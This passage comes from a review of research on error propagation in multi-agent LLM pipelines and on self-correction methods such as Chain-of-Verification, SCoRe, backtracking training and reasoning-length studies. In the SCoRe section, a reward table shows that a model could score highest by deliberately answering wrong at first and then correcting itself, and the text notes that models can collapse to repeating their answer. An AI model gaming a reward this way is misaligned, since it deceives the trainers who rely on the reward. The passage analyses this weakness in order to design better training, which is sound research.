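Checks at each handover cut error survival by 42.2 percentage points compared with one check at the end. The researchers conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The experiment doesn't establish that, because the final check could only detect errors, while the handover checks also passed corrections to the next agent. A final check that sent the report back with a list of wrong numbers might also have worked, since the matching program in the first experiment still flagged 67.1% of the errors after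 the last stage.

The apparent loss of quality is also uncertain. Some of the drop from 4.44 to 3.93 may be variation between runs, because reports given a final check that changed nothing scored 0.28 higher than reports with no check. The checks did cause some damage. In 87 of the 266 cases where they caught an error, the next agent removed the false figure without adding the right one. The rating measured only consistency, not accuracy.

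Checking early still makes practical sense. The first check provided nearly all the benefit, the three checks together took about 0.9 seconds, and only one of 266 interventions rejected a correct value. However, the method needs a reference value for every figure, so it can't test a claim about why costs rose. The researchers also did not try errors smaller than 5%, which would be harder to distinguish from rounding.

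### Why errors from outside get through

Tsui's models corrected most of the errors they found in a user's message. The Analyst also receives its error, the false $71.2 billion, from outside, but it builds on the figure. Tsui's models were given the whole problem and could solve it again, while the Analyst has no filing to check the figure against. Even GPT-4o, which was told to look for suspicious claims, missed 28% of the errors at the first stage.

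Claims also become harder to check at later stages because their form changes. To check the 8.3% increase, a reader needs both years' costs, and a phrase such as "significant cost headwinds" contains no number at all. The researchers argue that these changes of form destroy the information needed for checking. That is plausible, but their pipeline also withheld the filings and dropped some figures at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Agents could instead pass figures along in fixed fields with their sources attached, but the researchers list this alternative as untested.

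The planted figures are propagated errors, not snowballed ones. A program inserted them, and an agent starting a new session without the filings would have little basis for rejecting them.

*Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) covers agents that search for documents and then reason over several steps. Mishra argues that a detector comparing each step only with the previous one will accept a false premise, because every later step follows from that premise. Mishra's system, CHARM, therefore compares later steps with the documents the agent found at the start. It also tracks shifts in meaning and unexplained increases in confidence.

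The argument is sound, but the measurements are too weak to show how well CHARM works. Mishra reports that it detected 89.4% of 1,500 planted errors and raised false alarms on 5.3% of 500 clean runs, but the four groups of clean runs add up to 600. The alarm rule gives the three signals weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and requires a total of at least 0.55, so no signal can trigger an alarm alone. Yet the paper reports detection rates of up to 61.2% for single signals, which would require a different rule. In a small test on 50 failures that arose without planted errors, CHARM flagged 38, but the test included no successful runs, so it can't show whether CHARM distinguishes failures from successes.

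### Unsupported claims in clinical cases

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers planted the errors. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MedBench v5*, instead tracked claims that the models made up themselves while working on medical cases over several turns. They wrote eight versions of each of 90 cases, which withheld evidence, delivered it late, added a contradictory statement, or combined these changes. A judge model marked every claim that the information available at that turn did not support.

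Two of the measures concern what happened to these claims later:

persistence = unsupported claims that reappear in later turns / all unsupported claims the model introduced,

reuse = times a model used such a claim as a premise / opportunities to do so.

The table compares the original cases with those in which some evidence was missing and some arrived late. Each figure is an average over three models, and every row includes Claude Opus 4.7.

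| Cases | Unsupported share of factual claims | Persistence | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 text cases | 10% → 11% | 14% → 24% | 9% → 13% |
| 15 cases with images | 11% → 16% | 9% → 36% | 7% → 25% |
| 25 agent tasks | 17% → 18% | 24% → 38% | 19% → 17% |

The models fabricated only slightly more information when evidence was missing and late, but they held on to their fabrications much more often. Persistence rose for all three models in every row, although reuse fell for two of them on the agent tasks. Ding and colleagues connect the persistence to models' failure to notice contradictions and update their diagnoses.

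When evidence was either missing or late, adding an explicit contradiction to the case lowered persistence for every model and type of case. When evidence was both missing and late, it did so in seven of nine combinations of model and type of case. This resembles how readily models give up an answer when someone objects to it, but here the models could weigh the contradiction against the rest of the case.

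There are two reasons to be cautious about the persistence figures. First, it is reasonable to repeat a guess that later evidence confirms, but the published definition does not make clear whether the judge would still count it as persistent. Second, the benchmark's automatic scores correlated poorly with human ratings (0.26 on 440 answers from its open-ended tasks), although the three human raters agreed fairly well with one another. Ding and colleagues report no such comparison for the judge that tracked unsupported claims.

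## Checking claims in a separate pass

The program that caught most of the false company figures at the first handover could compare them with the correct figures. Someone who asks a chat model a question rarely has such a reference, and the easiest checker to use is the model itself. The result of the check then depends on whether the model, while checking a claim, can see the answer that the claim was meant to support.

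Zhang and colleagues kept that answer out of the context in their recognition test to measure errors. A verification pass aims to remove errors by checking a draft's claims in a separate step before the model revises the draft.

### Chain-of-Verification

In the recognition test, researchers chose which claim to ask about. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had the model do this as well. Their method has four steps:

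1. The model drafts an answer. Asked for politicians born in New York, ChatGPT began its list with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg.
2. The model reads the question and the draft and writes verification questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. The model answers them. It gives Chicago for Clinton, Queens in New York City for Trump, and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. The model compares these answers with the draft and writes a final version, which now begins with Trump and no longer includes Clinton.

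The versions of the method differ mainly in what the model can read at step 3. In the joint version, it writes the questions and answers together, with the draft still in its context. In the two-step version, it answers from a context that holds only the questions. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate context, so the answers can't influence one another either. Factor+revise adds a step in which the model compares each answer with the draft before the rewrite.

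The paper's illustration of that comparison contains a mistake. The draft says that the Mexican-American War followed the US annexation of Texas in 1845. The verification question asks when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the model is supposed to notice that the answer, 1836, contradicts the draft. But both dates are right, because Texas seceded in 1836 and the United States annexed it in 1845. A model that followed this example would delete a true statement because the question was about a different event.

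### What hiding the draft added

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method on Llama 65B, a 2023 Meta model without chat training. For the easier lists, the model had to name people of a given profession born in a given city. For the harder ones, it had to name members of categories such as Mexican animated horror films. Precision for lists is the share of names that are correct. For biographies, an automatic fact-checker measured the share of statements it could support.

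| Version | Draft visible to the checker | Precision, easier lists | Precision, harder lists | Biographies, supported statements | Statements per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | | 0.17 | 0.12 | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint | yes | 0.29 | 0.15 | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Two-step | no | 0.36 | 0.21 | not tested | not tested |
| Factored | no | 0.32 | 0.22 | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Factor+revise | no | not tested | not tested | 71.4% | 12.3 |

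As expected from the principle, the versions that hid the draft always did better than the joint version, which kept it in view, but the difference was modest. Checking with the draft in view added 4.9 of the 15.5 points gained on biographies, hiding the draft added 2.9, and the explicit comparison added 7.7.

Much of the improvement also came from deleting claims. On the easier lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call that loss relatively small, though it is more than a third of the right names. The average answer shrank from three or four names to one. The biographies lost much less correct information. Multiplying the columns gives roughly 9.3 supported statements before the check and 8.8 after factor+revise, while unsupported ones fell from 7.3 to 3.5.

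About 17% of the names in the easier lists were right before checking, whereas the model answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly. Some of that gap is unrelated to the draft, because it is easier to recall where a given politician was born than to come up with politicians born in a given city.

The form of the question also matters. On the harder lists, the factored version reached a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes/no question proposed, whether or not it was true. In the snowballing experiments, the concern was the opposite, a habit of answering No. An open question, such as where someone was born, guards against both habits because it can't be answered with yes or no.

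### Reviewing an answer in the same conversation

Most people use a simpler check and ask the model to look over what it has just written. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on models of that year. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again, without being told whether its first answer was right. This is intrinsic self-correction, in which the model relies only on its own judgment.

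| Model | Questions | First answer right | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | common sense | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

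Asking a model to review its answer gives it no new information about the question, but suggests that something is wrong. In one example, Terry eats two yogurts a day and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days, but when told to find problems with this answer, it reported a mistake it had not made. The common-sense questions were multiple-choice, and the wrong options often sound relevant, so a model prompted to reconsider its first choice has a plausible alternative. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the request on Llama-2 and GPT-4-Turbo. The wording changed how much accuracy fell, but none of the three improved it.

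Huang and colleagues found that two earlier studies reporting large gains from self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when to stop reviewing. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. But the rule prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, and a model that has to try again after a wrong choice has fewer options left.

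A model can also be too lenient with its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten frontier models and found that they often rated the same action more favorably when it appeared in their own turn. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just generated.

A new session should remove this leniency, but there is little direct evidence that it does. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that it had generated, each with five planted errors. Reviews in a new session had an F1 score of 28.6%, not significantly different from the 27.1% for a single review in the original session. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%. The first version of the paper claimed that new sessions clearly beat single reviews in the original session, but Song withdrew the claim after finding that the records of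 one run could not be verified. The new sessions in these experiments still contained the entire document, whereas the factored checker in Chain-of-Verification is given only a single question.

### The break-even point

A check helps if the answers it repairs outnumber the ones it spoils. Suppose that 30 of 100 answers are wrong, and that the model rewrites every answer the checker flags and gets the rewrite right 70% of the time. (All these figures are invented.)

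| | Good checker | Poor checker |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among wrong answers | 80% of 30 = 24 | 40% of 30 = 12 |
| Flags among right answers | 10% of 70 = 7 | 40% of 70 = 28 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 24 × 0.7 = 16.8 | 12 × 0.7 = 8.4 |
| Right answers spoiled | 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 | 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 |
| Right answers in the end | 70 + 16.8 − 2.1 = 84.7 | 70 + 8.4 − 8.4 = 70 |

A poor checker flags right and wrong answers equally often and replaces them with new ones that are no better on average, so accuracy stays the same despite the extra text.

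More generally, let w be the share of wrong first answers, t the share of these that the checker flags, f the share of right answers that it flags, and r the chance that a rewrite is right. The check raises accuracy if

w × t × r > (1 − w) × f × (1 − r).

In the example, this reduces to t > f. If only 10% of the first answers are wrong and r is still 70%, t has to be almost four times f. The poor checker would then lower accuracy from 90% to 82%. A strong model therefore needs a checker that is much better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a weak model does. This may partly explain why GPT-4's accuracy fell on mathematics problems that it had nearly all got right at first.

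The calculation overstates how much the good checker helps, because the questions a model gets wrong tend to be the hard ones, and a rewrite is less likely to succeed on those. If rewrites were correct for 40% of the flagged wrong answers and 90% of the flagged right ones, the good checker would raise accuracy to about 79% instead of 85%.

### Where newer models gain

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of change for newer models. Each model reviewed its own answer without outside help. One task was to find true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, a problem whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The other two tasks in the table were multiple-choice questions from a reasoning benchmark and from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test. The two middle columns are percentages of all questions.

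| Model and task | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 17.9% | 0.0% | 75.6% → 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, logical formulas | 14.5% | 0.4% | 78.6% → 92.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 12.75% | 13.25% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert exam | 11.0% | 8.5% | 11.0% → 13.5% |

On the formulas, the models could test every proposed solution, and they changed almost no right answers to wrong ones. On the expert exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more than three-quarters of its few right answers, which suggests that it had been guessing both times.

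Taken together, the five models improved on every benchmark after review, so the "cannot" in Huang and colleagues' title no longer holds. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also reported gains from self-correction, which were steadier when the models could consult outside sources. But the gains are uneven. Gemini Pro, already strong, improved only from 84.0% to 85.1% on the multiple-choice reasoning questions. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier work, had concluded that prompted self-feedback did not work on general tasks but that some tasks were exceptionally suited to it. The logical formulas are clearly one of those tasks.

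### Finding the wrong line

A checker has to find the faulty step in a chain of thought before anyone can repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and correcting mistakes separately. They collected 2,186 chains of thought by Google's PaLM 2 on tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. In one chain, the model sorts four words and drops "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were, but the best model, GPT-4, located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.87% of cases.

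To repair wrong answers, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where the mistake was. The program deleted everything from that step on, had the model rewrite the step with more randomness until it came out different, and let the model continue from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Using a randomly chosen step instead corrected 5% to 22%, so knowing the location at least roughly doubled the success rate.

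It also made up to 11% of the right answers wrong. On the shuffled objects task, it corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers and changed 6.7% of the right ones to wrong ones. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model with 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one with 99% would drop to 92.8%. By the same arithmetic, the method stops helping at an accuracy of about 87%. That threshold is uncertain because each task included only 45 chains with right answers, so the 6.7% represents just three chains.

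The researchers then simulated checkers that identified the faulty step only some of the time. For most tasks, corrections helped more than they hurt once the checker was right in about 60% to 70% of cases, an accuracy GPT-4 did not reach overall. A later study, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), found that models had trouble locating the error even when given a reference solution.

Checking every step also leads to more false alarms. As the prompts made the models generate more text per chain, the models wrongly found mistakes in more of the chains that had none. If a checker wrongly flags 10% of true claims, a reply with ten true claims has a 65% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the flags are independent.

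Wrong solutions can be harder to catch when a stronger model writes them. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote solutions with 15 that judged them. Weak writers contradicted themselves, which made their errors easier for the judges to notice. Strong writers carried an early mistake through consistently, and the judges accepted more of their wrong solutions. In the pencil problem, too, the line after the mistake contained no new error.

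### Mistakes that writer and checker share

A separate pass removes the influence of the draft, but the model still has the same knowledge it had when it wrote the draft. Chain-of-Verification would probably have confirmed GPT-4's false claim about Willis Smith and Dartmouth, because the model repeated it in a new session.

The overlap may go beyond missing facts. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to medical questions about images, in a new context and without knowing who had written them. A model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's errors were. Presumably, whatever made the answer look right to the model when it wrote it also made it look right when it checked it.

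A different model has only partly different knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

A second model can still find errors that the first one misses. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used the same 30 documents with their 150 planted errors. Two new-session reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had generated the documents, found 64 of the errors. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85, or 56.7%. On the 145 errors that allow a comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that is not significant. The mixed pair may therefore have done better than Claude alone because GPT-5.4 is a better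 reviewer, not because it is a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker outside model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

In about 9% of their false alarms, the outside reviewers seem to have relied on faulty or outdated knowledge, most often reporting that a real feature or tool did not exist. Song's figures are rough because a program matched findings to planted errors by line number and keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

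### Evidence from outside the model

Tools avoid the problem of shared mistakes because their results do not depend on what a model remembers. A calculator multiplies 13 by 745 correctly even if the draft has the wrong answer. Huang and colleagues, who were sceptical of unaided review, recommend outside feedback where it exists. They regard running the tests as a perfect check for a program with a clear specification, and the error messages help the model fix the code.

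For facts, the equivalent is a document. Dhuliawala and colleagues did not use a search engine but expected one to improve their method, Chain-of-Verification. In their comparison, Chain-of-Verification did better overall than the search-based service Perplexity AI, but Perplexity AI did better on very rare facts.

Later systems check claims against retrieved documents. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that keeps the verification questions but answers them from retrieved texts. If its confidence in an answer is low, it searches again, and it flags for the user any claim it cannot verify. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) splits an answer into claims that make sense on their own and compares each with the retrieved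 text. The model that does the splitting cannot see that text, so the evidence can't affect how it words the claims, just as hiding the draft keeps it from affecting the answers to verification questions.

A checker can use a document to confirm a birthplace, but documents are less useful for checking a step in the middle of an argument, and the checker can still misread them. The models that failed to find an error in a solution they were shown already had all the evidence they needed.

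### The cost in extra text

For a draft that needs ten verification questions, the joint version of Chain-of-Verification calls the model three times: once for the draft, once for the questions and answers, and once for the final text. The two-step version makes four calls, the factored version 13, and factor+revise 23. Many of these calls are short and can run at the same time, but the reader still has to wait for the final version or read a draft that may be wrong.

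Huang and colleagues used three model calls for one review in the same conversation and five for two reviews. They argue that any such method should be compared with other uses of the same number of calls. The obvious alternative is self-consistency, which generates several answers and takes the most common one. On school mathematics, a newer correction method, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers, reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses. A simple vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%, up from 76.7% for a single answer. Neither Stav and colleagues nor Dhuliawala and colleagues compared their methods with a vote, so voting might achieve some of the gains they report with less computation. Voting is harder to apply to a biography, because no two drafts contain the same statements.

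Reviewing a document in a new session can cost less because the model has less text to process. Song estimates that a typical document is 5,000 tokens or less, while the conversation that produced it is 50,000 or more, and a review in the same session has to process that whole conversation again. More text doesn't always improve a correction either, since *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that small models become less accurate as their self-corrections get longer.

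Some developers try to avoid the separate pass. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains models to verify facts as part of their own reasoning and reports fewer wrong answers with little loss of right ones.

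## Training models to backtrack

A model that backtracks abandons a step while it is still writing and continues from the point before that step. A verification pass starts when the draft is complete, and by then several lines may depend on a mistake.

### Correcting or deleting

In the pencil problem, the model has to subtract 50 from 168 and divide the result between two classes. Suppose it writes 128 instead of 118 and then backtracks.

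| | Written correction | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | "168 − 50 = 128. Wait, that should be 118." | "168 − 50 = 128", which a program removes, then "168 − 50 = 118" |
| What it reads when it divides by 2 | both 128 and 118 | only 118 |

After the model writes a correction, the wrong number, 128, is still in the context and can influence the next line. But the correction is in the context too, which makes the model less likely to write 128 again.

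Deleting a mistake removes both its influence on later text and the record of it. The model then has the same context it had before the mistake, so it computes the same probabilities. If the incorrect 128 had a probability of 90%, the model will write it again nine times out of ten, or every time if the program always takes the most probable token. Deletion therefore needs some randomness or a hint to get a different answer, as well as a way to detect the mistake.

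### Pretraining on mistakes and corrections

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried both approaches in *Physics of Language Models*, using school-style problems generated by a program. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the numbers of backpacks in different classrooms, and the solution has to calculate each quantity after the ones it depends on. The typical mistake is to start on a quantity too early.

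The researchers trained models from scratch on such problems. A model trained only on error-free solutions with at most 15 operations solved 78% of the test problems that needed 23 operations.

To test deletion, they trained a small detector to predict, from the model's internal state just after it had named the next quantity, whether the model could calculate that quantity yet. The detector was 99% accurate, but most of the cases were easy, and it caught only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes. Whenever it flagged a mistake, a program deleted the sentence and the model tried again, up to ten times per solution. Accuracy rose only to 80%.

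For written corrections, the researchers changed the training text. Before each step of a solution, a program inserted the beginning of a wrong step with a fixed probability, then a special token meaning "back", then the right step. The token deletes nothing, so the false start stays in the context. With an insertion probability of 50%, accuracy on the same test problems reached 94%, even though the model had seen fewer problems. (The researchers kept the total number of training tokens the same.)

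With an insertion probability of 20%, a correct step was still the most likely continuation, so the model did not learn to make mistakes all the time. It backtracked fewer than 0.3 times per problem. That is enough to explain the rise from 78% to 92% at this setting, which requires only about one successful correction per seven problems.

Ye and colleagues then tried to teach the skill to a model that had already learned from flawless solutions. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. With 20% insertions, accuracy was between 63% and 79%, depending on the size of the added set. Training all the parameters on as many tokens as the original training had used gave 88%. The researchers conclude that corrections belong in pretraining, the first stage of training.

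That seems to conflict with Tsui's result, where fine-tuning on a few thousand reasoning traces greatly reduced a Llama model's blind spot. The difference may be that the training data for Ye and colleagues' models contained no corrections, whereas Llama was trained on ordinary text, which contains some. Fine-tuning can probably bring out a behavior a model already has more easily than it can create one.

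Real solutions rarely come with marked mistakes, so the researchers also tried a crude substitute, using the start of a later step from the same solution as the mistake. At a rate of 20%, this worked nearly as well, with 91% accuracy. At 50%, accuracy fell to 61%, perhaps because many of these supposed mistakes were legitimate steps and the model learned to withdraw correct work.

### SCoRe and the problem of making no edits

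*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes training Google's Gemini models on their own mistakes. The model answers a problem, reads a message that there might be an error in its solution, and answers again. The message is the same whether or not the first answer was right. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 52.6% on the first answer to 41.4% on the second.

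The researchers first trained the model to imitate transcripts in which the second answer corrected the first, but it kept changing right answers to wrong ones. Training on wrong answers paired with right ones gave a small gain of 1.8 points. When they added pairs in which both answers were right, the model's revisions no longer turned wrong answers right or right answers wrong.

Imitation had a second weakness. The transcripts contained the original model's mistakes, but training changed the mistakes the model made. As training went on, the model got better at repairing the answers in the transcripts and worse at repairing its own new ones.

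Reinforcement learning avoids that mismatch because the model practices on answers it has just written. But rewarding only the second answer does not teach a model to correct itself. The model can get the same reward on the training problems by improving its answer on the second attempt, or by writing its best answer the first time and repeating it. Ordinary training led the model to the second strategy, so both answers improved but the gap between them did not grow.

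The researchers' method, SCoRe, has two stages to prevent this:

1. Only the second answer earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can therefore earn more only by improving on its first answer.
2. Both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus of α × (r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

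In a later reimplementation, *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) set α to 10. This gives the following totals in the second stage, excluding the penalties for drifting from the original model.

| First answer | Second answer | Rewards for correctness | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right | right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| wrong | right | 1 | +10 | 11 |
| right | wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |

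By these totals, a model would do best by deliberately getting its first answer wrong. Kumar and colleagues' model evidently did not do this on the mathematics problems, because its first answers improved. The last two columns of the next table are percentages of all problems.

| Task and model | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
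| Mathematics, with SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Programming, Gemini 1.0 Pro | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Programming, with SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

The paper's headline result for mathematics is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, which went from lowering accuracy by 11.2 points to raising it by 4.4. Changing fewer right answers to wrong ones accounts for 14.4 points of the improvement, and correcting more wrong answers accounts for only 1.2. In programming, most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers.

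Kumar and colleagues also compared self-correction with voting, which many studies of self-correction don't do. A vote among 32 separate answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. A vote among 16 answers, each corrected once, also required generating 32 answers in total but raised accuracy by 10.5 points.

SCoRe corrects only finished answers. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar idea within a solution. After a wrong step, the model learns to prefer a correction to the step it would otherwise have written next. In the pencil problem, it would favor "No, that is 118" over "128 ÷ 2 = 64", which carries the error forward.

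### Reinforcement learning on final answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, that wrote corrections to its own reasoning without being directly rewarded for them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training, which started from a base model and skipped the usual fine-tuning on examples. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer, which a program could check, and another for placing its reasoning between the required markers. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

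For each problem, the model wrote 16 replies, and the training scored each against the group:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 replies are correct and all 16 have the required format, each correct reply scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct replies more likely and those of the wrong replies less likely. If "Wait" and a recalculation appear more often in correct replies than in wrong ones, the model will write them more often.

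During training, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its replies grew much longer, and it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often when reflecting on its work. DeepSeek attributes the longer replies solely to the model's own adaptation, but it also doubled the maximum length late in training, which caused a jump in reply length.

DeepSeek's best-known example is an "aha moment" in which the model stops while solving an equation to re-evaluate its solution. The printed lines before this point contain no mistake, and afterward the model squares both sides of the equation, just as it had before. The excerpt omits some lines where the model may have corrected something, but the printed lines show only a restart.

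Reinforcement learning seems to have amplified a habit of reflection that models had already picked up from their pretraining text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested a base model on 500 mathematics problems and found that it wrote "wait" and "aha" before any reinforcement learning, though more self-reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy. *SRPO* (2025) reports that reflection and backtracking increased over the course of training, and *Logic-RL* (2025) found that words such as "check" and "verify" became more frequent without any sudden jump.

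### When to go back, and how far

Deletion methods need a signal that something is wrong. *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (2023) uses the model's probabilities, which tend to drop where a false statement begins. If the next token's probability is below a threshold, the program goes back and looks for another phrase. Low probability is a poor signal for snowballed errors, because a false factor may be quite probable once the model has said that a number is not prime.

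Other methods train the model to produce the signal to go back. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) uses training examples that contain a correct beginning, a wrong step and then a special backtrack token, so the model learns when to go back and to what point. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) does something similar for image descriptions, using a token that marks doubtful phrases. When the probability of that token gets too high, the program returns to the end of the previous sentence and the model tries again with more randomness. If that keeps failing, the program can add a hint to the question.

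Going back a single token rarely helps. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) started from texts in which the very next token had been a mistake. Trying again from the same point gave a correct result 33% of the time, compared with 37% after deleting one more token and 79% after deleting eight. Some earlier choice, not wrong in itself, had evidently left the model with few good ways to continue. *FoE* (2026) describes the same problem in chains of thought, where correcting a later mistake leaves the original one in the context to produce more.

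Researchers have tried different ways of handling the harmful text that a model retracts. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), a reset token hides the retracted text from the user but leaves it in the context, where it can help the model write a safer reply. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) uses a token that specifies how many of the preceding tokens to delete.

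*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) lets an agent delete its later steps and return to an earlier state by calling a tool and giving a reason. The agent keeps a short lesson about what went wrong. This addresses the main weakness of deletion, although a mistaken lesson would also stay in the context. *AgenticRag-R1* (2026) instead hides the rejected step from the model for the rest of its output.

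Whether a model does better by backtracking or by starting again depends on the task. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin and Alvarez-Melis (2025) gave models the same amount of computation for either one long search with backtracking or several independent attempts. Backtracking worked better on Sudoku but worse on CountDown, a number puzzle. They found that training on fixed search records can lock a model into a poor strategy, and that training it to write out every step can discourage it from working things out internally.

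*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) varied the number of backtracks in the examples that models saw before reinforcement learning. Zero backtracks worked best for one kind of puzzle, one backtrack for CountDown, and many for Sudoku. In a preliminary test on mathematics problems, examples with one backtrack led to 25.74% accuracy, compared with 20.78% for examples with none.

### The cost of second thoughts

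Reasoning models write much of their reasoning after they have reached their answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) looked for the first step at which each of five models would already have given its final answer. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step. Some of that text may still be useful as a check, since further reasoning could have changed the answer.

These checks seldom fix errors, however. Across eight models, *First Try Matters* (2025) found that usually fewer than 2% of reflections changed a wrong answer to a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" before the model has found its answer, which may change the reasoning, from a "wait" afterward, which introduces a recheck of an answer already settled. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) used a stricter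 test for real changes of reasoning and found them in only about 6% of chains. These changes generally did not raise accuracy.

Longer reasoning can also lead a model to abandon a right answer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on difficult science questions with different token limits. The last column shows the number of changes from right to wrong divided by the number from wrong to right.

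| Token limit | Accuracy | Harmful changes per helpful change |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 41.4% | 0.28 |
| 6,000 | 52.5% | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 55.6% | 1.18 |
| 16,000 | 53.1% | 2.84 |

The loss after 10,000 tokens is small, but the extra 6,000 tokens bought nothing.

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) had ten reasoning models answer each question 16 times and compared chains of thought for the same question, so that difficulty could not explain the differences. Longer chains and chains with more reviewing were generally less accurate, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on mathematics when it reviewed more. Errors may cause the extra reviewing, because a chain that goes wrong gives the model more to review. The share of steps in abandoned attempts predicted failure more consistently than length or reviewing did.

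According to *Know When to Stop* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning improves accuracy but leaves models with a limited ability to fix wrong intermediate answers. The paper's alternative, DASH, uses the answers a model commits to along the way as training signals. DASH often increased the rate of successful corrections.

### From mathematics to facts

A model can check a subtraction by redoing it, but it cannot derive someone's birthday by reasoning. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) found that, on trivia questions, thinking corrected some of the Qwen3 models' wrong answers but also changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

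Thinking helps when the model has stored a fact but can't recall it immediately. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), thinking recovered 40% to 65% of such facts, compared with under 20% of the facts that the model did not seem to have stored. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes most of the gain to related facts that the model writes down first, which make the right answer easier to recall. Recalling a fact this way is a different skill from noticing a mistake and going back.

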